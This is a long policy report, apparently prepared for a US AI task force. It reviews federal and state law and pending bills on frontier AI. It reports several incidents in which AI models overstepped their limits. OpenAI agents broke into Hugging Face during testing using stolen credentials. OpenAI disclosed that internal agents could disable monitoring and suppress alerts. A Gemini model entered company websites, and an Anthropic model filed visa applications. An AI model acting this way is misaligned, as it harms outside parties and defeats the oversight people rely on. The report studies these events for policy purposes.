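Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, so the review of current law that Clayton promised will mostly cover presidential directives, older statutes written without AI in mind, and a few new state laws. The directives have had plenty of attention, but they place almost no direct duties on AI companies.

### The June order on testing

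Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for the voluntary testing framework whose documents Cairncross's office has declined to produce. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies until August 1 to design the framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access to the model and help choose the "trusted partners" outside government who will get early access.

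The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners, and the public release may come much later. Trump had put off signing an earlier version of the order in May because he worried that its 90-day window would help Chinese competitors, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026).

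The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, after consulting other officials. The director uses a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities and a threshold that the agencies set. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but had weak cyber capabilities would fall outside the definition. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary program for evaluating models before release (Insurance Journal, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026), but the order gave the decision on coverage to the NSA.

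Developers may not learn much about how the agency reached its decision, because the government will share the results only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that developers would have little ability to challenge a finding, because the record is classified and no standard is defined. This is tolerable while companies can decline to join the program, but it would be a serious problem if the program became compulsory. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but noted how much institutional structure it creates.

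The order binds federal agencies but lets developers decide whether to participate. One section says that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Commentators have read this too broadly. SOFX, for example, wrote that the order "bars" the government from imposing such requirements. If an agency already had that power under a statute, the order would not take it away, though no agency clearly has it.

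The framework is also poorly suited to failures like the summer's. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during the company's own testing. If government testers get access to a model a month before its release to partners, it could easily have escaped by then.

### The national security memorandum

On June 5 Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It affects companies only if they sell to those agencies, directly or as subcontractors.

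The consequences for those companies could be large. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no supplier can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to Kratsios and the national security adviser within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements.

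Clayton holds part of this power because, as director of national intelligence, he is responsible for directing terminations that involve certain intelligence systems. He can therefore make an AI company lose a customer, though he still cannot order the company to make its models safer.

This leverage reaches several of the leading developers. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. But the memorandum is mainly about giving soldiers and spies dependable tools. The government seems more likely to use its leverage against a company that restricts military use of its model than against one whose model hacks an outside party during testing. Agencies can also apply the pressure unevenly. Insurance Journal reported that the NSA and other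 parts of the government had kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth moved in March to remove it from military workflows.

The memorandum requires AI systems that the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This requirement is a sensible starting point for the work on model control that the task force has given the science advisers, but it currently covers only systems the government buys or builds for national security.

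### The order against state AI laws

Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, addresses state AI laws. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explained that the order required the Commerce Department to evaluate these laws and refer some for possible lawsuits, and the FTC to issue a policy statement on how its own statute applies to AI. Attorney General Pam Bondi then created a team to challenge state laws in court. Her Department of Justice memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quoted Trump's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

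The order binds those federal agencies but does not suspend any state law, so an AI company in California must still obey California's rules unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. To win in court, the Justice Department has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. There is little federal law on frontier models for a state law to conflict with. The Supreme Court also made one constitutional argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork even though most of the farmers who bore the cost were in other states.

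AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ AI Litigation Task Force 2026* (2026) listed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, among the laws the team was assessing. The listing is weak evidence that a lawsuit is coming, and SB 53 remains in force.

### The FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act is probably the most useful general statute, because it does not require the FTC to prove that a company meant harm. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

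The FTC has used both ideas against companies with poor data security. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed its unfairness case against Wyndham, a hotel chain from which hackers had stolen customers' payment details. The agency could argue that a developer with a badly secured test environment is in a similar position, except that the danger comes from inside the environment.

One weakness in that argument is that the FTC would need to show a substantial injury to consumers, and the most obvious victim of the July hack was a tech company. The agency can count small businesses as consumers, but it would have an easier case if the hack had exposed ordinary users' data or interrupted a service they relied on.

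The remedies are also limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the act's broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually negotiates an order and seeks fines if the company later violates it. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the agency's main ways of getting customers' money back. And in 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a "reasonable" security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order to contain frontier models would have to be more specific, and experts have not agreed on what containment is adequate.

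### Computer-intrusion law

According to OpenAI, its agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. If an employee had done that on purpose, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking.

The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under this act and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws. That works when a criminal sends an AI agent to steal data, because the agent is a tool and the person who sent it had the necessary intent.

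The act works badly when no one directed the agent to break in. Its main hacking offenses apply only when a person intentionally accesses a computer or knowingly sends harmful code. One of them covers damage caused recklessly, but the prosecutor still has to prove that the intruder meant to get in without permission.

A model cannot be a defendant, and a company is normally guilty of a crime through the acts and state of mind of its employees or other human agents. Calling the software an "agent" does not help prosecutors, because the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Showing that employees were merely careless would not be enough either. Prosecutors would have a better case if they could show that employees knew a model was attacking outsiders and let it continue, or suspected it and deliberately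 avoided finding out.

The act also lets victims sue for damages, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But since 2001 it has barred such suits over negligently designed software. Congress was presumably thinking of bugs that let hackers in, but a developer whose AI system hacks someone could now use this exception as a defense.

### Product liability

Product liability is mostly state law. A person hurt by a defective product can often recover damages from the maker without proving carelessness, so the need to prove intent is not an obstacle here either.

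The first difficulty is whether an AI model is a product at all. Courts developed product liability rules for physical goods and have disagreed about whether they apply to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in a case brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product at that early stage, but the ruling did not settle the question for other courts.

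Even a court that accepted the argument would struggle to apply it to the summer incidents. Strict product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. A model that escapes from an internal test is not yet on the market, so Hugging Face would be closer to a neighbor harmed by a factory fire than to a customer harmed by the factory's product.

A neighbor would normally sue for negligence, which requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Many courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the costs of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers may count as such losses. Claims for physical injury are much stronger. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died, the family would have a far clearer claim than Hugging Face does.

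### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face hack. His claims don't depend on what the model intended. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Bonta claims OpenAI is a "public nuisance" under state law because its practices could endanger the public, institutions and critical infrastructure. He also claims that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

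Both claims are about OpenAI's own conduct. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted the allegation that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

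Public nuisance is an old claim that governments first used against things like blocked roads and foul smells. California cities and counties later used it against companies that had sold lead paint. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld much of their victory because the companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. This precedent makes it important for Bonta to prove what OpenAI knew before July.

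OpenAI's lawyers can also find plenty to use in the precedent. Lead paint was in a huge number of homes, whereas the July hack was one episode, and Bonta is relying heavily on the danger of worse ones. Causation can also be hard to prove. In 2021 an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers because the local governments had not adequately connected the companies' marketing to the harm. Bonta will need good evidence for his central claim that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, as Lecher (2026) summarized it in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

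Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone reported that the suit cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. It also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures were valuable to the public, but other developers may now hesitate to publish similar findings, which would be a problem for a task force that wants companies to report more.

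OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the hack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

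The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, but it may not help much in court. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would have more difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack. A stronger defense is that no lab knows how to prevent such behavior completely, so a judge would have trouble saying which safeguards the law required. OpenAI's improvements since July could also make a court order seem less necessary.

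The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. A court can compare what OpenAI told customers with what its staff knew, without deciding how a company should contain a frontier model. A final ruling on either claim is very unlikely before the task force's February deadline.

### The enforcement committee

Clayton told CNBC that the government would deal with any wrongdoing involving AI through the FTC or the Justice Department. The task force plans to have the two coordinate through a committee, led by Ferguson, on what Reuters called "law enforcement and responsibility".

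The agencies have complementary powers. Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, while the FTC can act against a misleading safety claim without proving intent. Both could take an interest in the same incident. Coordination would spare a company from answering the same questions twice and make each agency less likely to assume that the other had the case.

The committee can speed up enforcement but cannot fix the statutes. Ferguson also has an interest in how the committee divides up cases, since he could recommend that the FTC keep its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic even if the Justice Department wanted to take it over.

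In November the Justice Department set up a task force of its own. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it would coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force. The new task force is separate from the litigation team that Bondi created in January, which targets state laws rather than misuse of AI.

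On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. In the nine-page memo, the department cites the White House accord and expects companies to have rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The department also said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI.

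The guidance gives the accord a little legal weight. Prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge it and how harsh a penalty to seek, and a signatory that had ignored its own promises would look worse to them. But this matters only if they have evidence of a crime. If a model broke out without human help, they would still face the problem of intent.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

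Three states have written laws specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, about six weeks before the task force's report is due.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', was above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test exempts universities and most start-ups from those duties. The computing test will become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing, and a very capable model could fall below the threshold. The law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

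A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security. Employees who report serious dangers get legal protection from retaliation.

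SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework, fails to publish the required documents, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Companies write their own commitments under both SB 53 and the accord, but only SB 53 lets the state take them to court for breaking them. The fines are small for these companies, since a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day.

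Unlike the June order, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risk that such a model will get around human oversight. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could be alarming and still fall well short of that threshold. This helps explain why older claims such as nuisance are useful to Bonta.

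New York's law is similar. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, and the state has already opened registration for these developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with lawmakers removed that ban. The law creates a permanent oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers.

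Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies claim. Its law also covers large frontier developers, and requires them to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called this the first such requirement in any state. The law makes the outside check promised in the accord a legal duty, backed by civil penalties, although the auditors will face the same shortage of agreed standards.

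All three laws let the developer decide whether to release a model, and the Justice Department's litigation team could challenge all three. But if the task force wants examples of rules that already bind frontier developers, it will find better ones in these states' laws than in federal law.

| Situation | Closest existing law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A model hacks an outsider during a test | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | A person who intended the break-in |
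| An unreleased model causes financial damage | Product liability and negligence | A sale, and often a way to recover purely financial losses |
| A company breaks a public safety promise | FTC Act | A fine for the first violation |
| A dangerous model is close to release | June 2026 executive order | A duty to let the government test it |
| A supplier's model proves hard to control | NSPM-11 | Any hold over companies without national security contracts |
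| A company overstates how safe its models are | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Compulsory outside audits before 2028, and any outside Illinois |

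## Steps Congress could take

Clayton has said that the task force will explore what steps Congress might take, which does not commit it to recommending any. It can draw on the many AI bills that members of Congress wrote during 2026. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

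### Options from least to most demanding

The task force could recommend no new law and keep relying on the accord and existing authorities. It recently gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The accord had no timeline, so the deadline makes it noticeably stricter. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, and the gaps in existing statutes would remain.

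A slightly bigger step would be to give voluntary testing a basis in law. The Commerce Department's testing center exists by decision of Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long draft called the Great American AI Act. One section would formally establish the center, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office.

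Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the draft also included $300 million over three years for the center to evaluate frontier models. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, ten times what the center gets now. The money would help it hire people who can spot dangerous behavior in models, though a developer could still decline to hand over its model.

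Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the center track how AI systems carry out the research that produces later AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Mandatory reporting would be the first real obligation on companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed that large frontier developers report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also have to set up a way for companies and their employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously, according to her office. In exchange, developers would no longer have to follow state laws on managing catastrophic risk.

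A reporting law depends heavily on how it defines an incident. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their June draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its definition covers theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Hugging Face hack would probably count as loss of control, even though it fell well short of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

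Congress could go further and require approval before release. In the fall of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to submit any system above a set computing threshold before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

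Requiring approval before release is the surest way to keep a dangerous model off the market, if the testers can recognize one. It would have done little to prevent the July hack, because that happened during OpenAI's own testing.

Liability could help with that case. A developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to secure its test environments, whether or not a regulator is watching. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But liability pays victims only after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

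The most far-reaching proposal is from Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would apply only to AI systems that outdo humans, but the task force is still very unlikely to recommend it.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is hard to place on this scale because it restricts states and usually eases requirements on companies. Congress could combine it with any of the other options, and most of the dispute has been over that combination.

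### The three main bills

Three proposals from late 2026 are more ambitious than most earlier ones. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff (D-CA) introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

Hashim and colleagues found the same basic structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ more in who does the testing and what a company must do before it can use a model.

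| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An under secretary of commerce for AI security (July version) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The commerce secretary and the department's testing center |
| What triggers coverage | Large spending on AI research and development (July version) | Release of an advanced model | Deployment of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
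| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| How the government blocks a model | Emergency order (July version) | Refusal of approval | Order against release, or an emergency halt |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, the government would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether a very large developer's safety plan is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A third-party auditor would then certify that the company was following its plan. Under the accord, outsiders check only whether a company's controls work, so FRONTIER would add a judgment of whether the plan itself is good enough.

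FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praised this design because private specialists can keep up with the technology better than detailed statutory rules can. That's a reasonable argument, given how quickly the models change. But the design would also make the government depend on the judgment of private firms that may want developers' business.

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary could directly order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one that the company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post found less in the bill about the office that would do the daily work.

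MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. That seems to overstate the current approach, since the June order's testing program is voluntary. Schiff had argued in September that Congress needed to require independent monitors inside all AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he cited Congress's failure to regulate social media as a reason not to leave the job to the industry.

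SAFE, the strictest, would require models to meet government safety standards and would place federal evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment. The Commerce Department's testing center could also require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Growth in capabilities would be hard to measure well enough to enforce a limit, but the draft also allows limits on development inputs, which could include computing power and would be easier to measure.

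The bills differ most on liability. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face hack almost exactly. The liability provisions in FRONTIER's July version mainly covered evaluators. According to PolicyRisk's summary, licensed evaluators would get broad immunity from lawsuits, with a narrow exception for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. That version would also exempt evaluators' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so a victim could find it hard to learn what the evaluators had known.

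The choice of trigger will matter more as models get cheaper to train. A computing threshold like the one in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would become outdated in the same way as SB 53's. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July tied coverage to research spending and argued that this would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. A spending test is harder to avoid through engineering, but it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous on top of another developer's published model.

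None of these systems would start quickly. FRONTIER's July version gave the new under secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing evaluators. Most of SAFE would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Trump signed SAFE on the day the task force's report is due, most of its requirements would begin in August 2028. Hashim and colleagues called this delay the draft's biggest problem. The agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a hurried standard could be useless, but incident reporting could surely begin sooner.

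### How they clash with the March framework

The White House sent Congress its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026, before the summer's incidents. The administration sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state AI laws it considered too burdensome. It advised Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also included protections for children and asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies understood what frontier models could do.

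All three bills conflict with the framework on the two biggest points, because they would create a regulator and let states keep stronger laws. SAFE's binding standards and MONITOR's licenses are also hard to reconcile with a light burden. FRONTIER comes closest to the framework because private organizations would do most of the checking, but its new under secretary would still have rulemaking authority.

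SAFE's liability rule conflicts less with the White House framework than it appears to. In the framework, the White House objected to states punishing developers when other people use their models illegally. SAFE would make developers pay for model actions that nobody intended. A Republican could consistently accept SAFE's rule and still oppose those state penalties, because in SAFE's cases there is no criminal user to blame.

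The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" on the day it came out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The task force hasn't said whether the framework is still its starting point. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, which suggests patience. None of the four leaders appears to have endorsed any of the three bills.

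However, two people close to the task force have a stake in the framework. In a December 2025 order, Trump directed David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who co-chair the council of science advisers, to prepare recommendations for legislation that would preempt state AI laws.

On July 1, Andrew Ferguson's FTC also voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's legislature had already replaced the act with a weaker one in May, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, so it is unknown whether the original would have survived in court.

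### Federal or state action

Congress has been moving away from preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan was narrower than that ban. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left alone laws on how people use them. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office.

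Many Democrats thought even this draft went too far. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A commentary from LawAI, a legal research organization, recommended against passing the draft as written but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

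The July FRONTIER Act took roughly that advice on preemption. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in only three areas: transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would leave states more power. Under what she calls "floor preemption", the federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

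In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, published in the online journal Just Security on December 2, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argued that Congress, not the states, must act decisively to control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. This argument fits frontier models well, because California can fine a developer, but its officials can't normally see the NSA's classified test results or negotiate with China. A model that escapes from a data center in one state can also attack a hospital in another, where the first state's regulators have no power.

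Supporters of a single standard also worry about cost. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that a single standard would give developers and investors the clarity they need. They proposed that state attorneys general help enforce it, so a state would lose its separate rules but could still sue a company if federal officials did nothing. The cost argument is stronger for small companies than for frontier developers, which can afford lawyers in three states.

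The best argument for keeping state laws is that states have passed some and Congress hasn't. If Congress preempted them with a weak standard, strengthening that standard could take years, and no state could fill the gap in the meantime. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) made this point with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

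States can also try ideas before Congress adopts them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed to win much support, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. CSIS saw these laws as a possible model for a federal law that would preempt the states. But the same record could reassure someone who fears a patchwork of state laws, because the ones that passed are fairly similar.

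Congress could accept much of both arguments by taking charge of testing and emergency orders, where the federal government has better information, and leaving state audits and whistleblower protections in place. EPIC's constitutional objection wouldn't rule out such a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the group, has argued that the president can't eliminate state laws, but Congress generally can when it regulates interstate commerce.

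A federal floor would still leave disputes for the courts to settle. If a state required developers to publish detailed results of cybersecurity tests, and federal law kept them confidential so that hackers could not use them, the state would call its law more protective and the developer would disagree. Broadband Breakfast has asked who would decide such disputes, and the answer could matter as much as the promise to keep stronger state laws.

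### The new Congress and Trump's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. The new Congress is scheduled to convene on January 3, 2027, about six weeks before the task force's report is due. Every bill that the old Congress has not passed will expire, so Schiff will have to introduce MONITOR again after only a month. When sponsors reintroduce their bills, they can merge them or recruit new supporters.

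Winning a majority lets Democrats choose which bills get hearings and votes. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she proposed a framework with mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). She could begin hearings in January without waiting for the task force, then call Clayton to explain why his report agreed or disagreed.

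Passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would almost certainly need many Republicans for that, and SAFE currently has one.

Maloy's reasons for backing it could appeal to others in her party. She wants developers to show they have "done their homework" before wide release and wants Utah and other states to have room for their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

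The task force's report could be most useful to Congress as an indication of which AI laws Trump would sign. A recommendation for mandatory incident reporting or a permanent testing center would make it politically safer for Republicans to support either measure. The administration and Democrats also have something to trade. The administration wants to override state laws, which it can't reliably do without Congress, and Democrats want binding rules, which need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A law that combined reporting, outside audits and narrow preemption of state laws seems more likely to pass than any of the three bills in its current form.

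If lawmakers can't agree, developers will still have to follow the state laws. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, before the report comes out, so the administration will be asking Congress to replace rules that companies have already begun to follow.

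## Planning for AI-enabled threats and reporting incidents

The task force has to write its response plans under current law, whatever Congress does in 2027. The plans would need to cover people who use AI to carry out attacks, AI systems that act outside their instructions, and adversaries who steal or copy models. The people likely to notice the problem and the people who can stop it differ from case to case.

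### What a plan has to cover

AI attacks directed by people are the most familiar problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts, close them and alert the targets. A developer has no such account records when attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The victim may then be the only one who can report the attack. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations included the security of open-weight models among the priorities he proposed for the task force.

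When a model acts outside its instructions, the outcome depends on how soon the developer's staff notice and whether they tell anyone. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that AI companies often disclosed their 2026 breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to The Verge, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites in May only after The Wall Street Journal approached the company.

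Theft is slower to cause harm but much harder to undo. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it anywhere and strip out its safeguards, and the developer has no way to switch off the copy. Competitors can also imitate a model without breaking in. They ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Clayton's intelligence agencies are better suited to this threat than to the other two, because they already track what foreign governments and companies are trying to steal.

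The plans need to work even if no one knows at the start which threat they are facing. If an AI agent is moving through a hospital's network, the staff can't tell whether it belongs to a criminal, a careless developer or a foreign spy agency with a stolen model. They need one place to call, and the government can work out the cause later.

### The October warning

On October 9, 2026, the task force's four leaders told AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the damage, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force did not yet have a plan, and its first official meeting was six days away. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

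The immediate cause was a report from Anthropic that one of its models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas during testing, one in May and 19 in August, through the public form on the State Department's website. According to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), staff had processed none of the applications and the model had not compromised the department's systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8, more than four months after the first application.

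The harm was small, but false applications waste officials' time, and a more persistent model could overwhelm a system that travelers depend on. The leaders called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent", but the second word is awkward here because fraud normally requires a person who meant to deceive, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic's staff meant to deceive anyone.

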